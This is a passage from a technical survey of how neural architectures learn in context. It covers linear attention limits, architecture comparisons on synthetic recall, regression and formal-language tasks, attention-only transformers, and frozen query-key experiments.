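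The fallback is less secure than it was, since SETH had been one of the main reasons to believe it. Chukhin gives it some unconditional support by proving that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers need nearly $N^2$ gates for vectors somewhat longer than $\log N$. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks, because they also add and multiply. Brunner and colleagues recommend replacing the refuted hypotheses with an older one, that satisfiability takes longer than $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps. It can replace SETH in many other arguments but not in this one. An algorithm for orthogonal vectors that took $N^{1.5}$ steps would solve $k$-SAT in about $2^{0.75n}$ steps, which is much slower than the new algorithms and consistent with the older hypothesis.

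None of this changes what a computer can do with a prompt of realistic length. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in any computer's memory. The original bounds were just as far from practical use, because they describe the worst case as prompts grow without limit. Comparing every pair of documents is also a different task from learning from examples. For ICL, the counting argument is better evidence against a fixed state, because it doesn't depend on a conjecture and applies directly to recall.

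### Feed-forward layers and nonlinear tasks

The gradient-descent construction fits a linear rule. Many tasks are nonlinear, and *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan, 2025) proves that linear attention alone cannot learn them, however many layers it has.

The proof follows the query token through the network. Let $z_q$ be its vector, which at the start contains the new input $x_q$, and let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the vectors of the examples. Each layer computes

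$$z_q \;\leftarrow\; z_q + \frac{1}{n}\,P\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^{\top}\Big) Q\, z_q ,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are weight matrices. The bracket contains only the examples, so the layer multiplies $z_q$ by a matrix that does not depend on $x_q$. The example tokens also attend only to one another, so the same is true in every later layer. After any number of layers, the prediction still has the form

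$$\hat y = \alpha + \beta\cdot x_q,$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ computed from the examples. Since the new input is independent of the examples, the expected squared error can't be lower than that of the best linear function of $x_q$. If the rule is $y = x^2$ and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the best linear function is the constant 1, and its expected squared error is 2. More examples or more layers cannot bring it any lower.

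The theorem assumes that the sum excludes the query. It doesn't cover ordinary causal linear attention, where a token also attends to itself, which adds a term of higher degree in $x_q$.

A feed-forward layer before the attention removes the obstacle. Sun and colleagues use a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear functions of the token's vector entry by entry and adds the result to the vector. It is a simplified version of the gated layers in many current transformers. For a one-dimensional input, it can turn $x$ into the features $(1,\, x,\, x^2 - 1)$. Any quadratic rule is linear in these features, so the attention layer can fit it with the same gradient step as before. For inputs with $d$ dimensions and random quadratic rules, one such block can reach an expected squared error of

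$$\frac{(d+2)(d+1)+d}{2n},$$

which goes to zero as the number of examples $n$ grows. The cost is width, because the block needs a separate entry for every feature. There are $\binom{d+2}{2}$ of them, or 231 when $d = 20$. Sun and colleagues prove that a single block can't avoid this cost by using some other feed-forward layer, but that a deeper network can divide the features among its blocks and update its estimate one group at a time. In that setting, depth can partly replace width.

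The proof shows that feed-forward layers are necessary for nonlinear regression with this form of linear attention. It does not establish that a standard transformer needs them, because softmax is itself nonlinear. With softmax, the weights on the examples depend on $x_q$ through an exponential, and the layer no longer multiplies $z_q$ by a fixed matrix. If all inputs have the same length, a sharp softmax head returns roughly the label of the example nearest to the query, which is a nonlinear function of the query. Sun and colleagues cite two earlier analyses in which softmax attention learns nonlinear functions in context. One assumes that the inputs come from a set of vectors at right angles to one another, and the other assumes that every prompt uses the same list of inputs.

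## Small models of many architectures trained from scratch

Researchers test what different architectures learn in practice by training small models from random weights on synthetic tasks. Each prompt contains a new problem of the same kind, such as a new table of pairs or a new hidden vector $w$, so a model can succeed only by using the examples. Researchers can then make the problems harder or the prompts longer to find where each architecture fails.

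### Harder tasks and longer prompts

Lee and colleagues compared thirteen architectures in 2023. Three are older recurrent networks (a plain RNN, the LSTM and the GRU), and two are convolutional (LightConv and DynamicConv). S4, H3, Hyena and Mamba come from research on SSMs, while RetNet and RWKV are closely related to linear attention. The other two are transformers that follow the designs of GPT-2 and Llama 2. All the models are tiny, with at most about 530,000 parameters.

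Lee and colleagues trained each architecture on three tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Associative recall used 20, 30 or 40 symbols, and linear regression used inputs with 5, 10 or 20 dimensions. Classification prompts contained labelled points from 2, 4 or 8 overlapping clusters, and the model had to label a new point. The models predicted every label in a prompt from the examples before it, with at most 31 such examples during training. Lee and colleagues trained each architecture 243 times, varying the learning rate, depth and random seed, and added 81 runs for architectures with fewer parameters per layer.

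In its best run, every architecture learned the easiest version of each task. On recall with 20 symbols, even the weakest was right 96 percent of the time after 31 examples. The hardest versions separated them much more:

| Architecture | Recall accuracy, best run | Recall accuracy, average | Regression error, best run | Regression error, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0.40 | 0.11 | 8.08 | 15.94 |
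| LSTM | 0.74 | 0.16 | 4.39 | 13.79 |
| S4 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 5.23 | 10.12 |
| RWKV | 0.80 | 0.55 | 2.44 | 4.37 |
| Mamba | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 2.55 |
| RetNet | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.13 |
| Llama 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

An accuracy of 0.80 is close to the ceiling for this version of recall. The 40 symbols form 20 pairs, and after 31 random draws the queried pair is missing from the prompt about a fifth of the time ($0.95^{31} \approx 0.20$). The last four architectures in the table therefore nearly solved the task in their best runs. In the regression task, a model that always answered zero would have an error of about 20, so the LSTM learned little in a typical run.

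The LSTM's best run, with a recall score of 0.74, shows that an LSTM can learn most of the task. But given its other score of 0.16, a researcher who trained only a few LSTMs would probably have concluded that they can't.

Some models failed in a different way when prompts were longer than those in training. The easiest recall task has only 10 pairs, and nearly all of them have appeared by the 31st example, so a longer prompt mostly repeats what the model has already seen. Even so, the best Llama 2 run fell from perfect accuracy after 31 examples to 0.34 after 127 and 0.05 after 1,023. After 1,023 examples, Mamba scored 0.27 and Hyena 0.04, while the LSTM still scored 0.99 and RetNet 0.90. On the hardest regression task, some models became worse than one that always answers zero. With 1,023 examples, Mamba's error was 41 and GPT-2's was 82.

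For transformers, much of the trouble came from positional embeddings. Attention alone does not account for word order, so most transformers add information about position. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, and Llama 2 rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Lee and colleagues compared five options in otherwise identical transformers. The choice made almost no difference up to 31 examples. With 40 symbols and 1,023 examples, the best run without any positional embedding still scored 0.98, and the best run with fixed sinusoidal embeddings scored 1.00. Learned vectors scored 0.05 and rotation scored 0.16. The collapse on recall was therefore not a limit of softmax attention. On regression, none of the five options solved the problem. Removing the embeddings worked best, but in 20 dimensions the error still rose from 0.01 to 16.

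The same comparison gave different results on text. When Lee and colleagues trained the five variants on short children's stories, the transformer without positional embeddings had the worst loss. ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, had the best loss, although it had done poorly on long recall prompts.

### Networks that read the whole prompt at once

All thirteen architectures have some part that moves information between tokens. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, trained plain MLPs, which have no such part. They gave the MLP the examples and the query joined into one long vector. They compared architectures by the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

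On noisy linear regression with 8-dimensional inputs, MLPs and transformers both came close to the best possible error once they had enough compute. With less compute, the transformers did somewhat better, but the results overlapped considerably. In a classification task, each prompt held eight points from a pool of 2,048 clusters, with 32 possible labels. The MLPs had slightly lower loss at small compute budgets, and loss ended near zero for both architectures.

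The plain MLP's regression error rose quickly with the number of examples in the prompt, and beyond 26 examples it did no better than always answering zero. The transformer and the MLP-Mixer generally stayed near the optimum. The MLP-Mixer alternates between an MLP that combines the features of one token and an MLP that combines one feature across all positions. The second MLP moves information between tokens, but training fixes its weights for each position, whereas attention computes its weights from the content of the prompt. In-context regression evidently doesn't need the weights that combine tokens to depend on content.

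The MLPs in these experiments rely heavily on the fixed input length. Each example has its own slot in the long vector, and the first layer has separate weights for every slot, so a single hidden unit can combine the third label with the query without moving information between tokens. A language model processes text of varying length, in which the useful example could be anywhere, and it applies the same weights at every position. An MLP would need new weights for each additional example, and what it learned about the third slot would not carry over to the fourth. Tong and Pehlevan got the same results when the number of examples varied, but a fixed input layer still limits how many examples fit. The result also doesn't mean that a transformer's feed-forward layers could learn in context by themselves, because each receives only one token's vector at a time.

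MLPs can, however, learn the comparison that recall depends on. Boix-Adsera and colleagues proved that an MLP can't learn to tell whether two symbols are the same if the symbols did not occur in training, but their proof assumed that each symbol has its own input unit. Tong and Pehlevan instead gave every symbol a vector from a randomly initialised embedding table, trained an MLP on half of the symbols and tested it on the other half. With more than about 500 symbols, the MLP did much better than chance, and with more than about 4,000 it was nearly perfect. Another task was to find which of five points on a circle lies closest to a query point. MLPs reached lower loss than transformers for the same compute, and they kept working when the radius of the circle changed, while the transformer quickly got worse.

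### When memorising is an alternative

A model can often predict text from information stored in its weights instead of from the prompt. Lee and colleagues trained models on images of handwritten characters from 1,623 classes, using a design from Chan and colleagues in which either method could be learned. Each prompt had eight labelled images and a query image. In a "bursty" prompt, three of the eight belonged to the query's class and three to one other class, so the answer was in the prompt. In the other prompts, the images were chosen at random and seldom helped. A model could also memorise the label of every class. To find out which method a model had learned, Lee and colleagues tested it on two new classes with randomly assigned labels, where memorised labels are useless and guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

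Without bursty prompts, no architecture learned in context. When half of the prompts were bursty, Llama 2 and Hyena showed a strong preference for ICL, and at 90 percent GPT-2, Mamba, H3 and RWKV also consistently learned in context. Even when all prompts were bursty, S4, RetNet, both convolutional networks and the three older recurrent networks mostly memorised. RetNet, which learned in context in only 2 of 108 runs, is the most surprising of these, given how well it did on recall and regression.

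So an architecture may be able to learn in context but rarely do so when it has an alternative. Someone who looks only at the best runs can miss this tendency, because every architecture except LightConv succeeded in those runs.

The number of different tasks in the training data also affects which method a model learns. Tong and Pehlevan drew the hidden vectors for regression from a fixed pool and varied the pool's size. All their architectures learned the vectors in the pool when it was small, and switched to a method that also worked for new vectors when it was large. Transformers switched at a somewhat smaller pool size than MLPs and Mixers.

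### Retrieval, parity and hybrid models

Mamba was among the strongest of the thirteen architectures on symbol recall. But in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) found a version of recall that Mamba could not learn. Each prompt listed 32 new pairs of random vectors, and the model then had to produce the partners of 4 or 16 of the vectors. Mamba's mean squared error stayed above 0.1 in every setting. It was 0.15 in the largest setting, compared with 0.00000025 for a transformer.

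The difference between the two recall tasks probably comes from the keys. A model that reads symbols can learn embeddings for them that hardly overlap. Random vectors are not learned, and 32 of them in 20 dimensions cannot all be at right angles, so a recurrent state has to deal with interference. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited size of the state. Doubling the model's width did not bring the error below 0.1, but they did not vary the size of the state separately, so the experiment does not show whether the state is too small or the model writes to it poorly.

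A single attention layer almost eliminated the error, which fell from 0.15 to 0.00006 when Park and colleagues replaced the middle two of the model's eight Mamba blocks with one attention layer and one Mamba block.

On sparse parity, transformers with up to 24 layers did no better than guessing after a million training steps, while Mamba learned the task with two layers. Each input is a list of ten numbers, all $1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of two of them, which the model has to identify from the examples. There are only 45 possible pairs and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so the prompt of up to 140 examples contains far more information than necessary. But no single number in the input predicts the label, which may make it hard for training to get started.

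This failure seems to come from training. The product of two coordinates is a quadratic rule, and Sun and colleagues showed by construction that a bilinear feed-forward layer followed by linear attention can fit quadratic rules from examples. Park and colleagues found that a transformer learned parity almost as quickly as Mamba if its first layer was a Mamba block. A version with fixed coefficients did about as well, so Mamba's input-dependent coefficients were not the reason. They suspect the block's short convolution or its gating, which multiplies the block's output by a second function of the input, but they did not test the two separately.

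The two architectures were closer on the other tasks, and performed about equally on linear regression. Mamba did worse than the transformer at learning decision trees, but better at regression when 90 percent of the examples were copies of the same meaningless pair. In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) also reported that Mamba closely matched transformers on simple function learning, as well as on language tasks.

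Park and colleagues combined the two in MambaFormer, a transformer that replaces the feed-forward layers with Mamba blocks and the positional embeddings with an initial Mamba block. It learned both parity and vector recall, with an error of 0.00000038 on recall, and matched the better of the two original architectures on most of the other tasks. A similar hybrid without the initial Mamba block could also learn parity but needed much more training. The order of a model's layers can therefore matter, as well as their types.

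These comparisons all date from 2023 and 2024, and none includes Mamba-2 or a model with the delta rule. *Visual Mamba* (2024), a survey of Mamba models for images, mentions that Mamba-2 did better than the original on some of these tasks, but calls for further investigation. In 2026, Arda and colleagues still found that Mamba-2 needed a rapidly growing state as the number of keys increased, so it shared the original's weakness in retrieval.

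### Learning a new formal language

While recall needs one item from the prompt and regression needs one summary of all of it, continuing a text in an unfamiliar style or format takes many small predictions that depend on what came just before. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) built the RegBench benchmark to capture some of this. A random automaton with 4 to 12 states generates each language by moving from state to state and writing a symbol at every step. The prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one language, about 380 symbols on average, and the model must predict each next symbol. A prediction is correct if the language allows that symbol at that point. The test languages do not occur in training.

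Akyürek and colleagues trained ten architectures. On associative recall, with prompts of the same average length, all but S4 succeeded after training on 5,000 examples. On the new languages, transformers did clearly better than the rest. Unless they had a very large training set, most of the others did worse than an n-gram model, which finds earlier occurrences of the last few symbols in the prompt and counts what came next. All the architectures failed with a single layer. Adding layers steadily improved the transformers, but the other models began to overfit.

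Inside a trained transformer, Akyürek and colleagues found attention heads that extend the induction head to longer matches. If the prompt contains A B C and later A B, such an "n-gram head" attends to C. For a match of $n$ symbols, the weight that position $i$ puts on an earlier position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} \propto \mathbf{1}\big[\,x_{j-1-k} = x_{i-k} \ \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, n-1\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The transformer's predictions were also closer to those of an n-gram model than to the true probabilities of the language. It had apparently learned to count continuations without working out the automaton.

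They then built this rule directly into other architectures. The new heads always attend according to the formula, and training adjusts only what the model does with the tokens they find. After training on 2,500 prompts, the accuracies were:

| Heads added | RetNet | GLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.526 |
| Matches of 1 symbol | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Matches of 1 and 2 symbols | 0.925 | 0.929 |
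| Matches of 1, 2 and 3 symbols | 0.940 | 0.946 |

GLA is a form of linear attention with input-dependent decay. An ordinary transformer scored 0.926. A few fixed heads were thus enough to close the gap, so the recurrent models had mainly lacked a way to find exact matches for the last few symbols. They did not need softmax attention with learned queries and keys. But the added heads are still a form of attention, since they select earlier positions by their content. They can run without a full key-value cache if the model keeps a table of the sequences it has seen, although that table also grows as new sequences appear.

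Park and colleagues got a similar result by adding ordinary attention to Mamba. After 15 passes through the RegBench training data, accuracy was 69.4 percent for Mamba, 92.6 percent for the transformer and 99.8 percent for the hybrid, MambaFormer. After 120 passes, Mamba reached 87.8 percent and the transformer 98.9 percent, so part of the earlier gap between them was due to how fast they learned.

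### Two early results on recurrent networks

Two earlier studies appear to disagree about whether recurrent networks can learn in context. As Tong and Pehlevan summarise them, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that plain recurrent networks and LSTMs failed at classifying images from examples under conditions where a transformer succeeded, while Xie and colleagues (2021) found that LSTMs did learn in context on a synthetic language. (The introduction to Lee and colleagues' paper attributes these findings the wrong way round.)

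Later experiments on the same tasks narrow the disagreement. In the image experiments by Lee and colleagues, recurrent networks still failed on average, but all three kinds had at least one successful run when 90 percent or more of the prompts were bursty, and the GRU had one even at 50 percent. Lee and colleagues attribute these successes to luck in their search over settings. The failure in 2022 therefore shows that training seldom finds the solution, even though the networks are capable of it.

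Park and colleagues repeated the synthetic-language task, called GINC, and confirmed the LSTM's advantage. With 64 examples in the prompt, an LSTM with 29 million parameters was right 96.4 percent of the time. A transformer with 86 million parameters was right 84.2 percent of the time, and a Mamba model of about the same size was right 87.1 percent of the time.

The remaining difference probably comes from what the prompt has to supply. GINC text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that produce symbols as they move between hidden states. Because the model has trained on this mixture, the examples in the prompt mainly have to indicate which process is generating the text. A fixed-size state suits this task because it can hold an estimate over a limited set of processes and be updated after every symbol. In the image task, the model has to store new pairings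 of images and labels and compare the query with each of them, and during training it could have memorised the labels instead of learning to do this.

RegBench helps test this explanation because it also uses artificial languages but requires the model to learn a new one from each prompt. Akyürek and colleagues draw the same distinction between learning a language and recognising one from training. In Park and colleagues' runs, the LSTM scored far below the transformer on RegBench, reversing the order on GINC. It reached 51.0 percent after 15 passes through the data and 73.5 percent after 120. Prompt length can't explain the reversal, because the GINC prompts were longer, at about 640 symbols. But the two benchmarks differ in other ways, and none of these studies varied only whether the language was new.

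### From synthetic tasks to text

Attention is not necessary for the easier tasks in these experiments, since every architecture tested can learn them in context. This conclusion does not extend to recall of unlimited size, which the counting argument shows is impossible with a fixed-size state.

It is also weak evidence about large language models, because the small models were trained on prompts with examples and rewarded directly for using those examples. GPT-3 acquired its few-shot ability as a by-product of predicting web text. A model trained that way may have several ways to lower its loss, and the image experiments show that architectures differ in which one they tend to learn.

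Lee and colleagues also trained all thirteen architectures, at about 33 million parameters each, on simple children's stories, which are closer to ordinary text than the synthetic tasks are. The transformers and Mamba had the highest token-loss difference. In most architectures this measure rose abruptly during training. Olsson and colleagues had seen the same jump in transformers and linked it to the formation of induction heads, but most of these models have no attention heads, so some other mechanism must produce it in them. Results on this measure only partly matched those on the synthetic tasks. For instance, S4 and H3 had almost identical token-loss differences, although H3 had been clearly better at recall and regression.

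Akyürek and colleagues' results on real text also differ from their results on formal languages. They trained models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. The transformer, which had been far ahead on new languages, had the highest perplexity at 16.96, compared with 16.55 for RetNet and 15.65 for GLA. Adding fixed n-gram heads lowered these to 15.82, 15.86 and 15.24. The transformer improved the most, although it could have learned such heads by itself. Heads that match only one symbol lowered GLA's perplexity by much less, to 15.54.

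Perplexity does not measure few-shot accuracy, so Lee and colleagues tested that separately with pairs of short sentences, the first describing something that happens to a child and the second stating whether the child is happy or sad. In nearly every architecture, accuracy rose over the first few examples and then levelled off. They suspected that the models had only learned to answer with one of the two words, so they swapped "happy" and "sad" in all the examples. A model could then succeed only by following the prompt against what it had learned from the stories. Most architectures failed. The notable exception was Hyena, which has no attention and improved steadily up to five examples of each kind. However, its accuracy on the unswapped version declined as examples were added, and Lee and colleagues could not reconcile the two results.

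## Models retrained with one part removed or frozen

Mamba and a transformer differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which part in-context learning depends on. A more direct test is to retrain one design with a single part removed or frozen at its random starting weights.

### Removing the feed-forward layers

Ndubuaku and colleagues compared their 20-layer attention-only model with three standard transformers, each matching it in depth, compute per token or number of parameters. All four models were trained on 105 billion tokens from SYNTH, a collection of synthetic documents with a lot of worked reasoning.

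They report loss in nats, which means it is computed with the natural logarithm. If one model's average loss is $\Delta$ nats lower than another's, it gives the correct token $e^{\Delta}$ times as much probability on geometric average.

| What the standard model has in common with the attention-only model | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Lead of the standard model (nats) | Ratio of probabilities |
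|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 | 87 | 0.470 | 1.60 |
| Compute per token | 9 | 43 | 0.263 | 1.30 |
| Number of parameters | 4 | 24 | 0.0055 | 1.006 |

Deleting the feed-forward layers therefore makes the model much worse, but adding attention layers with the same number of parameters reverses nearly all of the decline. On this text, feed-forward layers seem to matter mostly because they hold parameters. However, the extra attention layers need more compute, and at equal compute the standard transformer is clearly better.

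The 0.0055 difference is small but reproducible. A second pair of runs gave 0.0054, and two practically equivalent versions of the same model differed by only 0.0015. In a third pair, the standard transformer became unstable near the end of training, and the attention-only model finished 0.049 nats ahead. The gap at equal parameters also shrank with training, from 0.046 nats after 5 billion tokens to 0.019 after 30 billion. At 31.5 billion tokens, it stayed near 0.02 nats for models with 16 to 57 million non-embedding parameters, so it did not shrink with size.

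Ndubuaku and colleagues then looked at where in a document the attention-only model falls behind. Each SYNTH document has a question, a reasoning trace and an answer. After 31 billion tokens, the attention-only model was behind by 0.052 nats per token on questions, where the model has the least context, but by only about 0.01 on the reasoning and the answers. After 105 billion tokens, it was still behind by 0.038 on questions and slightly ahead on everything else. Both models had seen nearly all of these documents in training, so the figures help locate the gap but don't measure performance on new text.

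They had predicted that the gap would be largest on answers to memorisation exercises, but it was not. They then proposed that feed-forward layers help most where the context helps least, and predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats on educational web text, which has many such places. They trained a new pair of models on web text and measured a gap of 0.040 nats. This is only one pair, but the result is better evidence for their explanation than the earlier results that prompted it, because they predicted the range in advance.

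Measured by token-loss difference, an attention-only model could look like a better in-context learner than a standard one simply because it is worse at predicting the start of a text.

SciQ comes closer to testing whether the models use their context. Each science question has four possible answers and comes with a passage that contains the correct one. Averaged over three runs each, the attention-only model scored 74.2 percent and the standard model with equal parameters scored 66.1 percent. The worst attention-only run beat the best standard run. But the difference depends on the training text. The pair trained on web text scored 70.5 and 70.7 percent.

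Results were less consistent on LAMBADA, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. The standard model did better after training on SYNTH (13.4 against 11.1 percent) but worse after training on web text (18.1 against 20.3 percent). Ndubuaku and colleagues suggest that a model trained on text similar to the passage can infer the word from the passage, while a model trained on other text has to rely more on its weights. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

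None of these experiments measured few-shot accuracy, because the benchmarks gave no worked examples. The largest model had 87 million parameters, and most of the training text was synthetic. The study therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that small attention-only models can use information in a passage at least as well as standard models of the same size.

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested learning from examples more directly. Each prompt contains examples of a rule $y_i = \beta x_i + u_i$, where $u_i$ is noise. It then points to one example, $z$, and asks what its $y$ would have been if its $x$ had been $x'$. The correct answer is

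$$y' = y_z + \beta\,(x' - x_z),$$

so the model has to estimate $\beta$ from all the examples and also look up one of them. Attention-only transformers with 2, 4 and 8 layers all improved as the prompt grew. A model with feed-forward layers and no attention did no better than one that always guesses the mean, however many examples it received. It had no way to move information between tokens, unlike the MLPs of Tong and Pehlevan, which read the whole prompt at once.

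Feed-forward layers still helped in this task. Miller and colleagues spread eight attention heads over 1, 2, 4 or 8 layers, with and without feed-forward layers. Error fell with depth in both cases, and the eight-layer model with feed-forward layers had the lowest error. They held the number of heads constant but not the number of parameters, so the advantage could come from the extra parameters.

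A transformer may not need a feed-forward layer in every block, either. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) removed these layers from part of the network and enlarged the remaining ones to keep the total parameter count the same. Their models had 285 million to 1.2 billion parameters, much larger than the attention-only models. Concentrating the feed-forward layers in the middle 70 percent of the network worked better than the standard layout on several benchmarks. Keeping them in only 10 to 30 percent of the layers usually made the model worse and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 2 to 19 percent.

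Ikeda and colleagues think the models with very few feed-forward layers had too few nonlinear steps. This need not conflict with the small gap Ndubuaku and colleagues found at equal parameter counts, because their attention-only model had five times as many layers as the standard one. Ikeda and colleagues kept the depth constant, so their models had no additional attention layers to compensate. However, their benchmarks tested general language ability and knowledge, and provide little evidence about ICL.

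### Normalising queries and keys

An attention-only model did turn out to need one seemingly minor component. QK-normalisation rescales each query and key before the model compares them:

$$\hat q = \frac{q}{\mathrm{RMS}(q)}, \qquad \hat k = \frac{k}{\mathrm{RMS}(k)},$$

where RMS is the square root of the average squared entry. Learned gains then adjust the individual entries. Before these gains, the length of $\hat q$ and $\hat k$ is always $\sqrt d$, so the score $\hat q \cdot \hat k/\sqrt d$ must lie between $-\sqrt d$ and $\sqrt d$. For a head with 64 dimensions, the limits are $-8$ and 8. Without normalisation, scores can grow without limit during training, and the softmax may put almost all its weight on one token.

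When Ndubuaku and colleagues removed the normalisation step from their attention-only design, training diverged and ended with a loss of 8.28, compared with 2.13 for the 20-layer baseline. With normalisation, even a 48-layer model trained without trouble, with a slightly higher loss of 2.18. Learned gates on the residual connections made almost no difference at any depth.

They tested removing normalisation only at the learning rate they had chosen for the normalised model, and a lower rate might have prevented the divergence. They also don't report removing it from a standard transformer. The result is therefore about what keeps attention-only models trainable, and doesn't show that ICL itself depends on normalisation.

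### Freezing the attention pattern

Ndubuaku and colleagues tracked the stable rank of the query and key matrices, a measure of how many directions a matrix uses substantially. In all of these models, it hardly changed after the first quarter of training. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, asked whether these matrices need any training at all.

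The study compared a standard transformer with three modified versions. Frozen-QK keeps its query and key matrices at their random starting values, but still computes attention weights from the prompt. Frozen-MLP freezes the feed-forward layers instead. MixiT replaces the attention weights with random numbers that stay the same for every prompt. Each token still receives information from other positions, but the model cannot choose those positions based on their content.

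The retrieval task is associative recall with up to 30 pairs. In the harder $k$-hop task, the model has to make several such lookups in a row. For the string a d c a d a, it starts at the final a, finds the previous a and moves to the d that follows it. It then finds the earlier d and moves to c, which is the answer after two hops. The prompts had 100 symbols and required up to 16 hops.

| Model | Retrieval accuracy | $k$-hop accuracy | Loss on web text (nats) | Bits memorised per trained parameter |
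|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 99.99% | 3.05 | 2.98 |
| Frozen-MLP | 100% | 99.89% | not reported | 1.13 |
| Frozen-QK | 97.01% | 96.73% | 3.16 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 11.24% | 48.58% | 4.08 | 2.18 |

MixiT's retrieval score is no better than guessing. Picking a value from the prompt at random would be right about 13 percent of the time, given how the number of pairs varies. But MixiT matched or beat the standard transformer at adding ten-digit numbers and judging whether reviews were positive, so a general failure to train doesn't explain its low retrieval score.

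For retrieval, then, the attention pattern has to depend on the input, but the query and key weights don't have to be trained. But MixiT's mixing weights were random as well as fixed, and a trained fixed pattern might have done better. Tong and Pehlevan's MLP-Mixer learned regression with a trained fixed pattern, although regression averages over examples and doesn't require the model to pick one out.

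Frozen-QK succeeds because the attention scores depend on the token vectors as well as on the frozen matrices, and training can still change those vectors. Suppose that an earlier head copies b forward to the next token and applies a matrix $U$ to it on the way. When a later head looks for the token that followed b, the score before scaling is

$$e_b^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, U\, e_b ,$$

where $e_b$ is the vector for b. Training cannot change $W_Q$ or $W_K$, but it can change $U$. If $U$ roughly undoes the effect of $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, the score comes close to $e_b \cdot e_b$, which is large, while a token that followed c gets only about $e_b \cdot e_c$. Dong and colleagues did find a pair of heads like this in a trained Frozen-QK model, one attending to the previous token and the other to the correct value. They also prove that a single layer with frozen queries and keys can approximate any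 continuous function of the preceding tokens on a bounded set of inputs. The proof allows as many heads as necessary, so it says little about models of ordinary size.

Freezing these weights does hurt performance. As the number of pairs grew, Frozen-QK's retrieval accuracy fell sooner than the standard transformer's. Dong and colleagues describe Frozen-QK as competitive on language, and its loss was only 0.11 nats higher than the standard transformer's on web text, but it was 0.29 nats higher on Wikipedia text. The Wikipedia gap is about as large as the one between the attention-only model and a standard transformer of equal compute, although the models and texts were different.

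Freezing the feed-forward layers reduced memorisation far more than freezing the query and key weights. Each model had to learn 262,144 random pairs, so it could not infer the answers from the prompt. Frozen-MLP got 19 percent of them right, Frozen-QK 69 percent and MixiT 67 percent. (The paper's text gives the lowest figure, 1.13 bits per parameter, to Frozen-QK, but the accuracies and parameter counts in its table show that it belongs to Frozen-MLP.) The standard transformer got every pair right, so its figure of 2.98 bits per parameter may understate its capacity.

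Frozen-MLP's perfect retrieval score shows that this task doesn't require trained feed-forward layers. Frozen layers still compute random nonlinear functions of each token, which later layers can use, so the result doesn't show whether the model could do without feed-forward layers entirely. The attention-only experiments tested that.

### A small model that fails with frozen queries and keys

Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, reached the opposite conclusion about query and key weights. Each of their prompts contains 32 labelled points from two overlapping groups in 16 dimensions, and the model has to label a new point. The groups are centred at $k+\mu$ and $k-\mu$, with a new $\mu$ and $k$ for every prompt. A classifier that knew both vectors would use the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the new point $x$ is under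 one group than under the other:

$$-\tfrac12\|x-(k+\mu)\|^2 + \tfrac12\|x-(k-\mu)\|^2 = 2\mu\cdot(x-k).$$

Such a classifier would be right 84.6 percent of the time. The full transformer reached 78.3 percent, close to the accuracy expected from estimating the two centres from 32 examples. With the query and key weights frozen, accuracy fell to 49.6 percent, no better than guessing. Chaudhry and Gadkari conclude that the model has to learn a measure of similarity suited to the task.

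Their full results make this explanation doubtful. The frozen model also scored at chance on its training data (49.7 percent), so it had learned nothing that could have failed to generalise. Another variant kept its query and key weights trainable but received each point and its label as separate tokens. It also stayed at chance, although many transformers learn from prompts in this format. The training may have been too short or badly tuned for any design except the original.

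The task doesn't obviously require learned similarity, either. A model could estimate both centres from averages over all the examples, which attention with equal weights can compute. The feed-forward layers would then have to combine these averages into $\mu\cdot(x-k)$. So a solution may exist, but a network this small might have trouble learning it.

Depth is unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree. Chaudhry and Gadkari used two layers. Dong and colleagues also used two layers when they varied the number of pairs, and Frozen-QK still did far better than MixiT. The models differed much more in width, with 128 dimensions compared with 1,024. Both had four heads, so each frozen head had 32 dimensions in one study and 256 in the other. A random comparison in a larger space keeps more information about the tokens, which should make it easier for the rest of the model to adapt.

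The inputs also differ. Dong and colleagues use symbols, and the model can learn a separate vector for each one. In the likelihood-ratio task, the inputs are random points, which the model can only transform before it compares them. The studies may also differ in which other weights were trained. Dong and colleagues trained everything except the query and key matrices. Chaudhry and Gadkari write that only the value and output matrices were trainable, which may refer to the attention layers or to the whole model. They also tested a variant with all the attention weights frozen but the feed-forward layers and input projections trained, and it too stayed at chance.

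Neither paper varies these factors one at a time. Dong and colleagues also searched over learning rates and model sizes for every variant, while Chaudhry and Gadkari list a single set of training settings. Frozen-QK's success is therefore the more informative result, because one working model refutes the general claim that query and key weights must be trained. The failure shows that freezing these weights doesn't work for every small model and training procedure.

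### Removing short convolutions

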